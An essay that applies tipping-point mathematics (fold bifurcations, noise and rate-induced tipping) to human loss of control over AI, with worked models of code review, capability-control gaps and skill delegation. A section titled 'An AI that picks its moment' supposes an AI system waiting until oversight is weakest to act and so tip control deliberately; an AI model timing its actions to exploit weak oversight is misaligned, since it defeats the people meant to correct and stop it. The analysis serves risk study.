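# Bifurcation, noise-induced and rate-induced tipping as three routes to loss of control over AI

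## The three kinds of tipping, and what it means to lose control of AI

A system passes a tipping point when it leaves a steady state for a different one and does not return by itself. Examples include the collapse of a fishery, the shutdown of an ocean current and a power grid blackout. In the usual picture, some outside condition worsens slowly until it crosses a critical level. Dynamical-systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things change over time, recognises two other possibilities. A random shock can push a system out of its steady state when nothing else has changed. Outside conditions can also change too quickly for the system to keep up, even if the same change would have been harmless had it happened slowly.

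Researchers developed these distinctions mainly to study the climate and ecosystems. People who study AI risk describe a similar-sounding stage, after which humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the AI systems that matter. They call this loss of control. The route to it matters in practice because a cap on AI capability does little against a sudden shock, and defences against shocks would not help much if the problem is how fast conditions change.

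### A ball in a landscape

Tipping can be pictured using a ball in a valley, where the ball's position is the *state* of the system. The valley floor is a stable *equilibrium*, so if the ball is pushed a little way up the slope, it rolls back. It moves without momentum and never overshoots. The *basin of attraction* is the set of positions from which the ball would return to that floor. The hilltop at the edge is the *basin boundary*, and the ball's distance from it is the *margin*. The *forcing* is the set of changing outside conditions that reshape or move the landscape. For AI, the state might be how much effective control humans hold, and the forcing might be AI capability or the pressure to delegate decisions to machines.

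In symbols, dx/dt = f(x, λ(t)), where x is the state and λ the forcing. An equilibrium is a value of x at which f is zero when λ is held fixed. The landscape is also drawn for a fixed λ, but λ varies with time, so the landscape changes as the ball rolls.

If the forcing slowly makes the valley shallower, the ball stays near the floor until the floor and hilltop meet and the valley disappears. The ball then rolls away, no matter how slowly the forcing changed. This is *bifurcation tipping*. A bifurcation is a level of the forcing at which an equilibrium disappears or becomes unstable. In the most common case, called a fold or saddle-node, a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge and vanish. Reversing the last bit of change usually won't bring the ball back, because by then it is in another valley, which may persist long after the old one has reappeared. This need to reverse the forcing well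 past the point of collapse is called *hysteresis*.

In *noise-induced tipping*, the landscape keeps its shape but is shaken. Most shakes move the ball a little and it returns, but a large one, or an unlucky run of small ones, carries it over the hilltop.

In *rate-induced tipping*, the landscape moves too fast for the ball to keep up. The valley stays as deep as ever, but the whole landscape slides sideways. If it slides slowly, the ball follows. If it jumps so far that the new hilltop lies beyond the old valley floor, the ball is on the wrong slope without having moved. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, use this picture to explain why at least one *critical rate*, a speed that separates following from tipping, must lie between the slow slide and the jump. What counts as fast depends on the ball's *adjustment time*, the time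 it needs to close a given fraction of the gap to the valley floor. Usually the forcing crosses no critical level, and a safe equilibrium would still exist if the forcing were frozen at any moment.

### The 2012 definitions and a planet that freezes three ways

The classification comes from *Tipping points in open systems* by Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), published in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions A* in 2012. They define each kind of tipping using the quasi-static attractor, the stable state the system would have if the forcing stayed at its present value. In bifurcation tipping, a bifurcation of that attractor makes the system's output change abruptly or qualitatively. In noise-induced tipping, random fluctuations make the system leave the attractor's neighbourhood. In rate-induced tipping, the system "fails to track a continuously changing quasi-static attractor".

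None of this requires the change to be permanent. In one of their examples of rate-induced tipping, the system has a single equilibrium that attracts it from every starting point, yet fast forcing still pushes it far away. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) therefore distinguishes reversible from irreversible tipping, and it describes both noise-induced and rate-induced tipping as crossing a threshold, such as a basin boundary. For loss of control over AI, irreversible tipping is the main worry.

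To show that the mechanisms really are distinct, Ashwin and colleagues ran all of them in one small climate model. It gives the Earth a single temperature T:

c dT/dt = ¼ μ I₀ (1 − α(T)) − eσT⁴

The left side is the heat the ocean gains. The right side is the sunlight the planet absorbs minus the heat it radiates away, with μ equal to 1 at the present strength of sunlight. The albedo α is the share of sunlight the planet reflects, and it rises as the planet cools because ice is bright. This feedback produces a warm stable equilibrium and, at a lower temperature, an unstable one that acts as the basin boundary. If the temperature drops below that boundary, the planet keeps cooling towards an ice-covered state.

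In the bifurcation run, μ falls by 0.0004 a year. The warm equilibrium drops and the boundary rises. According to the equation, they meet at about 76 per cent of present sunlight, about 600 years after the start. In the noise run, every parameter stays fixed, and random disturbances move the temperature up and down until it crosses the boundary, which is about ten degrees below the warm equilibrium.

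The rate run has no noise and constant sunlight. The relation between temperature and albedo shifts smoothly from one setting to another, along a path that Ashwin and colleagues chose so that the model comes no nearer to a fold. The warm equilibrium moves up from 291.6 to 303.4 kelvin and the boundary from 281.3 to 293.6, which puts the new boundary above the old equilibrium, as in the sliding landscape. With a rate parameter of 0.18 per year, the planet lags behind the moving equilibrium and then catches up. At 0.19 it freezes, even though the equilibrium has moved to a warmer temperature. The critical value is about 0.185. The middle four-fifths of the shift takes about 24.4 years at the slower rate and 23.1 years at the faster one.

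All three runs use the same equation, but the bifurcation run uses different albedo values from the other two. With the noise run's values, a loss of only about 0.13 per cent of sunlight would bring the system to the fold, so the noise only had to push it out of a rather shallow valley. The runs show that each mechanism can cause tipping on its own. Ashwin and colleagues expect realistic systems to combine them. They say that speeding up a change can turn bifurcation tipping into rate-induced tipping, and sometimes prevents tipping altogether. Ritchie and colleagues add that a system can exceed a critical level without tipping if the time it spends there is short compared with its own timescale.

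### Losing control by degrees

Definitions of loss of control differ mostly in how severe and how lasting the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that a literal reading would include a coding agent that wiped a company's database against instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is much stricter, limiting the term to scenarios where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and it counts humans passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it.

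Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold, based on severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). *Deviation* covers events that cause "some harm or inconvenience" but are relatively easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* means "great damage or suffering" that is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is "maximally severe and permanent". In some passages they define this last degree as human extinction, while in others they give extinction only as an example.

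The border between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion of economic loss, a figure they adapted from a United States government risk assessment. From 130 works they extracted 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. Eight of these were Bounded, four were Strict, and none was a Deviation. They conclude that Deviation should not count as loss of control.

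Persistence matters more than severity in deciding whether an event is a tip. A mild but permanent loss of human influence would be one, but a vast disaster that humans end within a week need not be. Stix and colleagues' taxonomy uses the same cost estimate for both axes of its chart, so the chart cannot distinguish these cases. The taxonomy also excludes gradual human disempowerment as too uncertain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) fills part of this gap by noting that a permanent loss of human control need not end in extinction, but could instead lock in a dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity.

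The degrees of loss of control correspond only roughly to where the ball ends up in the landscape, since dollars of damage do not measure distance from a basin boundary. After a Deviation, the ball rolls back by itself or with a light push. In the Bounded case, it may lie in another valley, but people can still get it out with effort. In the Strict case, there is no way out.

Control over AI can be a matter of degree and still have a tipping point, just as temperature is a matter of degree and the model planet still tips. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting loss of control from open sources, describes loss of control as a matter of degree and expressly not a threshold event. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) also deny that control is binary. In their account it depends on who is supposed to hold it and at what level, so one group can be in control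 of a situation in which another has lost it. Tipping requires a boundary, with control tending to restore itself on one side and to erode further on the other. If human control merely declined in step with AI capability, and would recover in step if capability were cut back, there would be no such boundary and no tipping. Control could behave either way, so anyone writing a scenario has to give reasons for the behaviour they assume.

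### The point of no return

Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem", because it may be hard to say when control was lost. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) had already argued that forecasters should care less about the day AI systems hold political power than about the day people working to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much, which could come years earlier. He gives three examples in which no AI system holds political power. In the first, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it with human aims and rival developers will soon release their own. In the second, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government will take the danger seriously.

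In the landscape picture, the state has crossed the basin boundary but does not yet look different. The ground near a hilltop is almost flat, so a ball that has only just gone over the top rolls away slowly. In rate-induced tipping, the boundary may pass a ball that has barely moved. In the climate run at 0.19, the boundary overtakes the planet when the temperature is within four degrees of its starting value. The planet has been warming until that moment, so temperature readings would have given no hint of the freeze.

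In the comments under *The date of AI Takeover*, a reader objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions. For example, when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground depends on how strong a net one has. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that the post had already tied the idea to a "we" that has some influence now and could lose it. The reader was not satisfied, because they expected real influence to be so tangled that there would be no identifiable point, only a long series of partial losses.

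The first part of this objection also holds in the mathematics. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek use "points of no return" for cases in which reversing the trend in the forcing no longer prevents tipping, so the term is relative to one remedy. A faster reversal, or a push on the state itself, might still work, and a boundary that has moved past the system's state can sometimes move back. Anyone who announces that the point has passed should therefore say which remedies they mean. The second part, whether human control has a boundary at all, is an empirical question.

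*AI timelines and points of no return*, a later post on the same forum, LessWrong, led to a related dispute about a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still turn the systems off but the geopolitical will to do so has gone. One commenter replied that political will fluctuates and may emerge later. That seems right, and noise can push a ball back over the hill as well as out of its valley. "No return" would then mean that a return is improbable, and its probability would depend on the height of the hill as measured from the far side.

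### Literatures that have not yet met

Work on AI usually relies on one route at a time. In *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, Li and Lu (2026) model oversight as something that investment maintains and failure erodes, and loss of control as a fold bifurcation with hysteresis. Their equation includes the speed at which an AI system's behaviour diversifies, but treats it as another demand on overseers rather than a separate route to loss of control. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also analyses bifurcations, and in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which is about human dependence on AI, people's autonomy drops sharply at a threshold.

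The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* estimates that effective AI capability grows 12- to 15-fold a year and warns that this pace could outrun the institutions meant to govern it. Stix and colleagues come closest to noise-induced tipping. They describe a vulnerable society in which a single malfunction can trigger loss of control, but they do not model it stochastically.

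The two bodies of work occasionally overlap. *Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (2025), a physics paper about large groups of interacting units, lists all three tipping mechanisms in connection with the climate and discusses mixed populations of humans and AI models in a separate passage. Applying all three routes to human control over AI therefore means combining separate literatures, taking the mathematics from one and the scenarios from the other. The theorems carry over only under the assumption about society that human control behaves like the ball, pulled back on one side of a boundary and drawn away on the other.

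## Setting up the model: what is the state, what is changing, and what counts as a shock

To check whether human control behaves like the ball, a modeller first has to decide what the ball stands for. The model needs a state, a forcing, a time scale and a boundary between the system and its surroundings. These choices affect which kind of tipping the modeller will find. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) say this holds for real-world transitions in general in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, a review covering systems from magnets to segregated neighbourhoods.

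The modeller chooses where to draw the line between the system and its surroundings. Ashwin and colleagues start from a large system with very many variables and select a small part to check for tipping. They treat the influence of the rest of the system on that part as input. Some of that input may be a smooth trend and some may be noise, and which is which depends on the time scale. The climate scientist Klaus Hasselmann treated the weather as random noise acting on the slow climate of oceans, ice and vegetation. That works for studying centuries but is useless for forecasting tomorrow's rain.

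A model of loss of control over AI leaves out too much if it includes only the AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies methods from engineering safety, argues that an analysis must also cover the systems in which people deploy the AI and people's capacity to intervene in those systems.

### A firm that hands over its code review

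A hypothetical software firm gives more and more of its code review to an AI system. Code review is the check on each change to a program before it goes live.

The state x is the share of dangerous code changes that a human would catch and stop. The number of human reviewers would be easy to count, but it is a poorer state variable because it doesn't measure whether their review is effective. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that effective review requires good information, enough time to study it, and both the permission and the practical means to stop a change. Without these, approval is largely a formality. The firm could estimate x by planting known faults and counting how many its people stop.

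The forcing is the number of code changes per week, which grows as AI systems write more of the code. Suppose a reviewer who is out of practice needs six months to recover. Daily swings in volume then count as noise, growth over many years is slow forcing, and a doubling within a month is fast forcing. Suppose also that x has a stable equilibrium at 0.8 and a basin boundary at 0.4. Above 0.4, missed faults lead managers to hire and train people. Below it, reviewers are so out of practice that managers stop sending them hard changes, and their skills decline further.

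Now half of the senior reviewers resign in the same month.

The head of engineering defines the system as the whole firm, including its hiring and training. On this view the resignations are a shock, because they lower x itself from 0.8 to 0.5. The volume of code, the budget and the hiring rules have not changed, so the equilibrium and the basin boundary have not moved. Because x is still above 0.4, the firm hires and x climbs back.

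The leader of one product team borrows reviewers from a shared pool but cannot hire them. For this team the size of the pool is an outside condition, so the same resignations are a change in forcing. With fewer reviewers, the team's equilibrium drops to, say, 0.6 and its basin boundary rises to 0.5. Its x starts at 0.8 and falls towards 0.6 over the following months as the remaining reviewers begin to skim. The team has not tipped, but its margin has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1 and will stay there until someone refills the pool. After a few more resignations, the equilibrium and the boundary would meet, causing bifurcation tipping.

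Both descriptions are correct, and they lead to different questions. The head of engineering wants to know how large a loss the firm can absorb, while the team leader wants to know the staffing level at which review fails.

Extending the system boundary to include the AI supplier changes the model again. If the supplier improves its product using the firm's data, and the firm then delegates more because the product is better, the volume of AI-written code becomes a second state variable rather than an external input.

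Levels also nest, so if one team permanently loses effective review, the team has tipped but the firm has only suffered a shock. Chin and colleagues consider partial loss of control common in any complex system. They think people may recover from a loss of control caused by AI, but only if something at every relevant level can absorb the failure, reset and rebuild.

### AI capability as the state

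*A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026), a preprint posted in June, puts AI itself in the place of the ball. Its state X is AI capability. Its forcing F stands for outside drivers such as computing power, data and investment, and rises steadily with time:

dX/dt = F − aX(1 − pX)(1 − qX)

Expanding the right side gives four terms. F pushes capability up. The term −aX represents obstacles to progress. The term a(p + q)X² represents feedback, for instance when wider deployment generates data for further development. The cubic term −apqX³ represents limits such as energy, hardware or regulation, which matter most when X is large.

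If q is zero, the cubic term disappears. With the preprint's values (a = 0.4, ap = 0.005, and F rising by 0.03 per unit of time), capability stays near a low stable equilibrium until F reaches 8, after about 270 units of time, when the equilibrium vanishes in a fold. Once X is large, the squared term dominates, and in rescaled variables the equation becomes dY/dt = Y². Its solution, Y₀/(1 − Y₀t), becomes infinite at t = 1/Y₀, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. If Y starts at 1, it is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and infinite at t = 1.

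Any value of q above zero keeps X from growing to infinity. The equation then has a second stable equilibrium at a high level of capability, and X climbs slowly, then fast, then levels off. With the preprint's example values of a = 0.4, p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, the low equilibrium vanishes when F reaches about 0.115, and X moves from about 0.63 to about 3.2. This is tipping even though X stays finite, and it is hard to undo. The high equilibrium disappears only when F falls to about −0.115, so in this example capability would stay high even if the forcing dropped back to zero. The smaller q is, the longer the bounded curve resembles the runaway one, so we could not tell from a record of accelerating progress which one applied.

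X began as a temperature disturbance in a climate model, and the preprint neither derives it from AI engineering nor calibrates it against any measure of AI. The preprint also covers only bifurcation tipping. A larger problem for studying control is that the equation does not include human control, which could survive a jump in capability or fail while capability rose slowly. A jump in capability would still matter for control, because institutions would experience it as a very fast change in forcing. A bifurcation in one system could therefore cause rate-induced tipping in another.

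### A gap between capability and control

Sienicki and Sienicki bring control into the model by subtraction. They define a capability-control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The first term on the right is the consequential capabilities of AI systems. The second is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. By definition, the gap widens if capability grows faster than control.

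They draw only limited conclusions from this. The two quantities have no common scale, and rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 would not create one. With a single score, improvements elsewhere could also hide a failed safeguard. Even on a good scale, knowing whether the gap is widening or narrowing would not establish whether its size is safe. They allow that a given set of safeguards may become inadequate at some critical gap, but they give no value for it and note that reliability might decline gradually instead.

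Reaching a critical gap between capability and control would not by itself be tipping, because the gap could still close. Suppose capability grows by 2 units a year and control by 1, both from zero, and the safeguards become inadequate at a gap of 5. The gap reaches 5 after five years. Developers freeze capability a year later, when the gap is 6, and control keeps growing. After one more year the gap is back at 5 and still shrinking, so society leaves the danger zone after two years.

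Tipping requires feedback in which a wide gap causes further widening. Suppose capability is frozen, but overseers lose capacity whenever the gap exceeds 5, because they come to depend on the systems they should be checking. They regain capacity whenever the gap is below 5. If the excess over 5 doubles every year, a gap of 6 becomes 7, then 9, then 13, although capability has stopped growing. In this version, 5 is a basin boundary, and the freeze came too late because the gap had already passed it. Anyone who cites a widening gap as evidence of an approaching tipping point therefore needs to explain the feedback.

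Sienicki and Sienicki compare the interval between important changes to deployed AI systems with the time people need to respond adequately. A response time longer than this interval leads to rate-induced tipping only if the lag leaves the state on the wrong side of a basin boundary. It may not, because existing restrictions may already cover the change or the developer may postpone deployment.

### Recognising a tipping event from the record

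Nobody knows where the basin boundary of human control lies, or whether there is one. Climate scientists have a similar problem with ice sheets and ocean currents. In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) therefore define a tipping event by what an observer can record and what causes it: "a persistent nonlinear transition driven by a self-amplifying feedback process".

They deliberately avoid the usual terms "abrupt" and "irreversible". Whether a change is abrupt depends on the comparison, since the present loss of ice is fast for an ice sheet but slow compared with the forcing. Nobody can confirm that a change is irreversible without reversing the forcing, and even a linear system, which cannot tip, may fail to retrace its path if it has inertia. They also drop the requirement of an equilibrium, because a system under constantly changing conditions may never settle into one.

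Their test starts from a null model, which describes how the system would behave if it responded to the forcing in simple proportion, after some delay:

m dx/dt = −(x − x*) + βF(t)

Here x* is a reference level, β is the sensitivity to the forcing and m sets the delay. The null model must fit the record before the transition, fail persistently afterwards, and fit again once the observer gives it a new reference level. The new regime must last at least as long as the transition did. The observer must also trace the departure to a self-amplifying feedback that operates on the time scale of the transition.

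Suppose that at the software firm, x fell by 0.05 for every extra 100 code changes a week over two years. Volume then rises by another 200 changes a week. Under the null model x should fall by 0.1, but it falls by 0.4 over six months. The firm has tipped if x stays low for at least six more months, while again responding to volume in proportion, and if staff records show that managers had stopped giving hard changes to reviewers who were out of practice. If volume had instead risen by 800, the same fall of 0.4 would have been a proportional response, however sudden it looked.

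Börner and Dijkstra tried the test on simulations of the Atlantic overturning circulation in a climate model with about ten million variables. They fitted a null model to a run with intermediate emissions, in which the circulation recovered. When applied to a high-emissions run, in which the circulation stayed weak, it underestimated the weakening by more than five million cubic metres of water per second. In a second set of runs, a null model with oscillations lasting decades could not separate the runs that tipped from those that did not, but one with oscillations lasting centuries could. If the choice of null model matters this much for an ocean current, it will matter at least as much for human control over AI, where the records are short and nobody has settled on what to measure.

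The definition also has drawbacks for anyone worried about a permanent loss of control. Under it, we can identify tipping only after the new regime has lasted for some time, when it may be too late to act. The definition also covers reversible tipping, so we need a separate argument to show that a change is irreversible. Börner and Dijkstra leave applying the definition to socio-technical systems to future work.

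### Does human control behave like the ball?

Society may have no stable equilibrium to leave, and the historical evidence is mixed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual AI-risk scenarios, observes that societies have often escaped technological traps because self-correction restored a workable equilibrium, but that nothing guarantees the same luck with AI systems cognitively superior to humans.

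The theory does not require a steady state. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, note that the founding work on ecosystem shifts already counted cycles and chaos as regimes. Control over AI could swing between strict and lax periods and still have a basin, provided that disturbances fade. According to Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, a system moving from one steady state to another has a single critical rate, but if either state is cyclic or chaotic, there is instead a range of critical rates or a probability of tipping. If nothing pulls control back after a disturbance, the scenario describes a decline, and none of the three routes applies.

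A second objection is that one variable cannot describe human control. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) divides human capability into execution, oversight, exploration and framing (deciding what the problem is), and these need not rise and fall together. A programmer may still write good code after losing the ability to judge the AI's. Rocha and colleagues add that the phrase "tipping point" presupposes one state variable and one driver. With several of each, the critical values form a line or a surface. Hastings and colleagues explain that systems with many variables also usually have no landscape in the strict sense, though mathematicians can often construct a substitute.

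Models with more variables still have basins and boundaries. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), the state consists of a person's skill and their reliance on AI, and rising AI capability moves the boundary. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) tracks human viability, AI development and governance from a grid of 35 by 35 starting points. Of these, 52.5 per cent lead to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to AI domination and 7.0 per cent to a lasting state of low benefit. These shares of the grid can't be read as real-world probabilities, because there is no reason to think all the starting points are equally likely.

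One variable can be enough when the time scales are far apart. Ashwin and colleagues report a condition from earlier work on warning signs, which is that the forcing must drift much more slowly than the slowest part of the system recovers, and that part must recover much more slowly than all the others. The other parts have then settled by the time the slowest part moves, so the modeller can leave them out. Ashwin and colleagues warn that there is no general reason to expect the condition to hold. For AI, the slowest part might be the law. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, contrast incremental changes in law and policy with the exponential development of AI. If they are right about the speeds, the forcing is not slow, and the first half of the condition fails. A one-variable model may still be a useful first attempt, but its user should check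 whether adding a second variable changes the conclusion.

Social scientists have a further reason for suspicion because people have applied the term "tipping point" to almost anything. *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) found 23 distinct features in published definitions and no clear pattern by discipline. Börner and Dijkstra recall catastrophe theory, a mathematical account of sudden change that became popular in the 1970s and spread as far as psychology and linguistics. It lost its standing because people applied it loosely and proposed hypotheses that were hard to test.

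Careful attempts to find thresholds have also had discouraging results. Krueger and colleagues describe the search for the share of black residents at which white residents would leave an American neighbourhood. Early studies found no universal or predictable threshold. Later ones found thresholds that differed by city and were linked to racial attitudes, which have since changed. Even the textbook ecological case of shallow lakes is disputed, because some multi-year studies find that algae simply increase in proportion to nutrients.

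These cases are reasons not to assume that a threshold exists, or that a threshold found in one setting applies in another. They do not rule out tipping in human control, and critics can at least test a scenario that specifies its state, boundary and feedback. If there is a threshold, it probably differs between countries and changes with attitudes, so a single worldwide number would deserve little trust.

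### An AI that picks its moment

An AI system that waited until oversight was weak and then acted would be choosing its moment based on the state of the system. Its action would therefore be neither random noise, which is undirected, nor an independent forcing, which does not depend on that state.

Hastings and colleagues describe phase-dependent tipping, in which the same push tips a fluctuating system at one moment but not at another. Suppose the software firm's margin is 0.4 in most weeks but only 0.2 in the last week of each quarter, when everyone is rushing to meet deadlines. An accident that reduces x by 0.3 in a random week has a 1 in 13 chance of tipping the firm. An AI system that can cause the same damage and knows the calendar can act in the last week of the quarter and tip the firm every time. Past accident rates would therefore badly understate the danger from a deliberate act.

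Control theory, which Ashwin and colleagues mention alongside changing parameters and random disturbances, covers such inputs. In it, someone designs the inputs to steer a system towards a chosen result, possibly with imperfect knowledge of the system. For an AI that picks its moment, the useful quantity is the smallest push that would tip the system at the worst time. At the firm that is just over 0.2, even though the margin is 0.4 in most weeks. The basin boundary still means the same thing, but the usual probabilities of escape through noise no longer apply. If the AI keeps adapting to its overseers over months, the modeller should treat its behaviour as another state variable.

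Krueger and colleagues stress that people and organisations, unlike magnets and lakes, respond to incentives, expectations and one another. *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that awareness of a possible permanent loss of control already affects public sentiment and may feed back into decisions. A model that treats regulation as fixed will therefore overstate the danger if warnings lead governments to act, and understate it if warnings lead them to race to build AI.

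## Testing for a threshold in a slowly changing condition

A one-line equation is enough to show how bifurcation tipping works:

dx/dt = x − x³ − p

The variable x is human control, and p is pressure to delegate decisions, or to take them back when p is negative. People can direct and stop the AI systems that matter when x is near 1, but not when it is near −1. The term x makes control reinforce itself, as when practised overseers catch faults and so keep their role, and −x³ keeps x within limits. Researchers commonly use such cubic equations for tipping with hysteresis, according to *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (2021). Nobody has fitted one to human control, so the numbers below only illustrate the mechanism.

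### Collapse at one level, return at another

When p is zero, x settles at 1 if it starts above 0 and at −1 if it starts below, so 0 is the basin boundary. Raising p lowers dx/dt by the same amount at every value of x, which moves the controlled equilibrium down from 1 and the boundary up from 0.

| Pressure p | Controlled equilibrium | Basin boundary | Margin | Uncontrolled equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
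| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.67 | −1.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 | −1.13 |
| 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 | −1.15 |
| 0.40 | none | none | none | −1.16 |

The equilibrium and the boundary meet at x = 1/√3 (about 0.577), where x − x³ reaches its maximum for positive x, √(4/27) (about 0.385). If p exceeds 0.385, control falls to the uncontrolled equilibrium. As p approaches that value, the level of control alone would understate the danger, because at p = 0.3 control has dropped by about a fifth but the margin has shrunk by more than half.

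Suppose people notice the collapse and cut p back to 0.3. The controlled equilibrium exists again, at 0.79, but x is now at −1.13, far below the boundary at 0.34, so it stays there. Removing the pressure altogether only brings x up to −1. x climbs back to the controlled side only when p falls below −0.385, where the uncontrolled equilibrium disappears. Because of this hysteresis, people must reverse the pressure by 0.77 in total.

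The return level is negative only because of where the scale for p starts. If every value of p were 0.5 higher, collapse would come at 0.885 and return at 0.115, so control would come back while some pressure to delegate remained. The gap between the two levels would still be 0.77. Anyone who argues that a loss of control would be hard to reverse should therefore give reasons to expect a wide gap as well as a threshold.

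### Holding the forcing still

An analyst can test for this route by holding the forcing at one level, checking whether the good equilibrium exists and is stable there, and repeating this for every level the forcing will pass through. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek use the term "frozen system" for the system with its inputs held constant. The table above is such a test. If the good equilibrium stays stable at every level, the test rules out bifurcation tipping, and any collapse must come from noise or from the speed of change.

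For a written scenario, the test is to ask whether an institution with good oversight could keep that oversight if AI capability and competitive pressure stopped rising at a given point in the story and stayed at that level for decades. If it could at every level the story reaches, the scenario follows a route other than bifurcation, however gradual the decline looks.

The question has to be about an institution that starts with good oversight. If real control kept falling after the forcing was frozen, the good equilibrium might be gone, or it might still exist but the state had already left its basin, as in rate-induced tipping. A single large effort would restore control in the second case, but in the first it would fail until the forcing came down.

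The software firm from the previous section could test itself for a threshold by holding the weekly number of code changes constant for two years, several times the six months its reviewers need to recover, and then repeating this at higher numbers. If the share of dangerous changes that humans catch settled at 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.6, but at the next level fell almost to zero before settling, that would be evidence of a threshold. Lowering the number of changes again would show whether the share recovers at the same level where it collapsed. No firm would knowingly run this experiment to the end, so researchers would have to compare firms that have worked at different steady volumes, and those firms will differ in other ways too.

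### Why collapse comes late

Just past the threshold, the forces on the state still almost cancel. At p = 0.395 and x = 0.577, dx/dt is only −0.01, so the state moves slowly near where the equilibrium used to be.

If p rises by 0.01 per unit of time, a numerical solution of the equation gives x = 0.68 when p crosses 0.385. Four time units later, x is still 0.57. It passes the midpoint after about eight units, when p is 0.47. If an institution under no pressure closes about 63 per cent of a gap in six months, one time unit is a year, and the institution looks tolerably healthy for four years after its equilibrium has vanished.

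If p rises at a tenth of that speed, x takes about 19 time units to reach the midpoint, but p has reached only about 0.40 by then. Faster forcing therefore carries the system further beyond the threshold, even though the collapse comes sooner. According to a theorem in *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011), the overshoot in a slow passage through a fold grows with the two-thirds power of the speed of change. Cantisán, Yanchuk and colleagues (2023) also find in *Rate and memory effects in bifurcation-induced tipping* that faster change delays tipping, as does starting further from the bifurcation.

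The delay leaves time to reverse the change, and *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (2017) shows that a larger overshoot must be shorter to avoid tipping. Near this fold, p can peak at 0.435 without tipping the system if it falls back below 0.385 within about seven time units. If the overshoot is a quarter as large, p can stay above 0.385 for about 14 time units. Hastings and colleagues similarly argue that fairly quick action could rescue coral reefs even after they have in effect tipped.

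The fact that oversight works today is therefore weak evidence that it can be sustained at today's level of AI. It could still be working because the effects of earlier conditions have not yet worn off.

### A model of skill and delegation

The most detailed attempt to find such a threshold for AI is *The enrichment paradox*, published in March 2026 by three electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University, Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han. Their model has two variables, human capability H and the share of tasks people delegate to AI, D, both between 0 and 1:

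dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

In the first equation, people learn at rate α, but only on tasks they still do themselves. They learn more easily the more they already know, and the small constant ε (0.01) lets them relearn a little even from nothing. They forget at rate β in proportion to how much they delegate. In the second equation, delegation grows if AI capability K exceeds H. It also grows through social pressure, which has strength δ and depends on the average delegation D̄. If everyone behaves alike, D̄ equals D.

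The two most important equilibria are the autonomous state (H = 1, D = 0), in which people keep their full capability and delegate nothing, and the dependent state (H = 0, D = 1), in which they have no capability and delegate everything. Both are stable when K is below 1, and an unstable equilibrium lies on the boundary between their basins of attraction. The remaining equilibrium, with neither capability nor delegation, is also unstable.

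The frozen test holds K fixed and adds a little delegation to the autonomous state. With H = 1, delegation changes at roughly γ(K − 1)D, so it shrinks if K is below 1 and grows if K is above 1. At K = 1 the unstable equilibrium collides with the autonomous state, which still exists but no longer attracts. This is a transcritical bifurcation, which counts as bifurcation tipping. The hysteresis is worse than in the cubic example because the dependent state is stable at every K, so making AI less capable would never bring autonomy back.

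### Why does the simulation collapse near 0.85?

The simulations of Park, Kim and Han tip well before K = 1. Each run followed 100 simulated people for 200 steps, with 50 runs at each of 50 values of K. Average capability at the end was above 0.80 for K below 0.80, and then fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. The drop is steepest near K = 0.85, and changing the other settings moves this point within a range of about 0.82 to 0.92.

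They attribute the early collapse to random variation that carries people over the basin boundary before the bifurcation occurs, which would make the collapse noise-induced. This is possible in principle, because the boundary moves closer to the autonomous state as K rises. With their baseline settings, the unstable equilibrium that forms the boundary lies at a delegation rate of about 0.09 when K is 0.85, 0.06 when K is 0.90 and 0.03 when K is 0.95. The next section covers how long such an escape takes.

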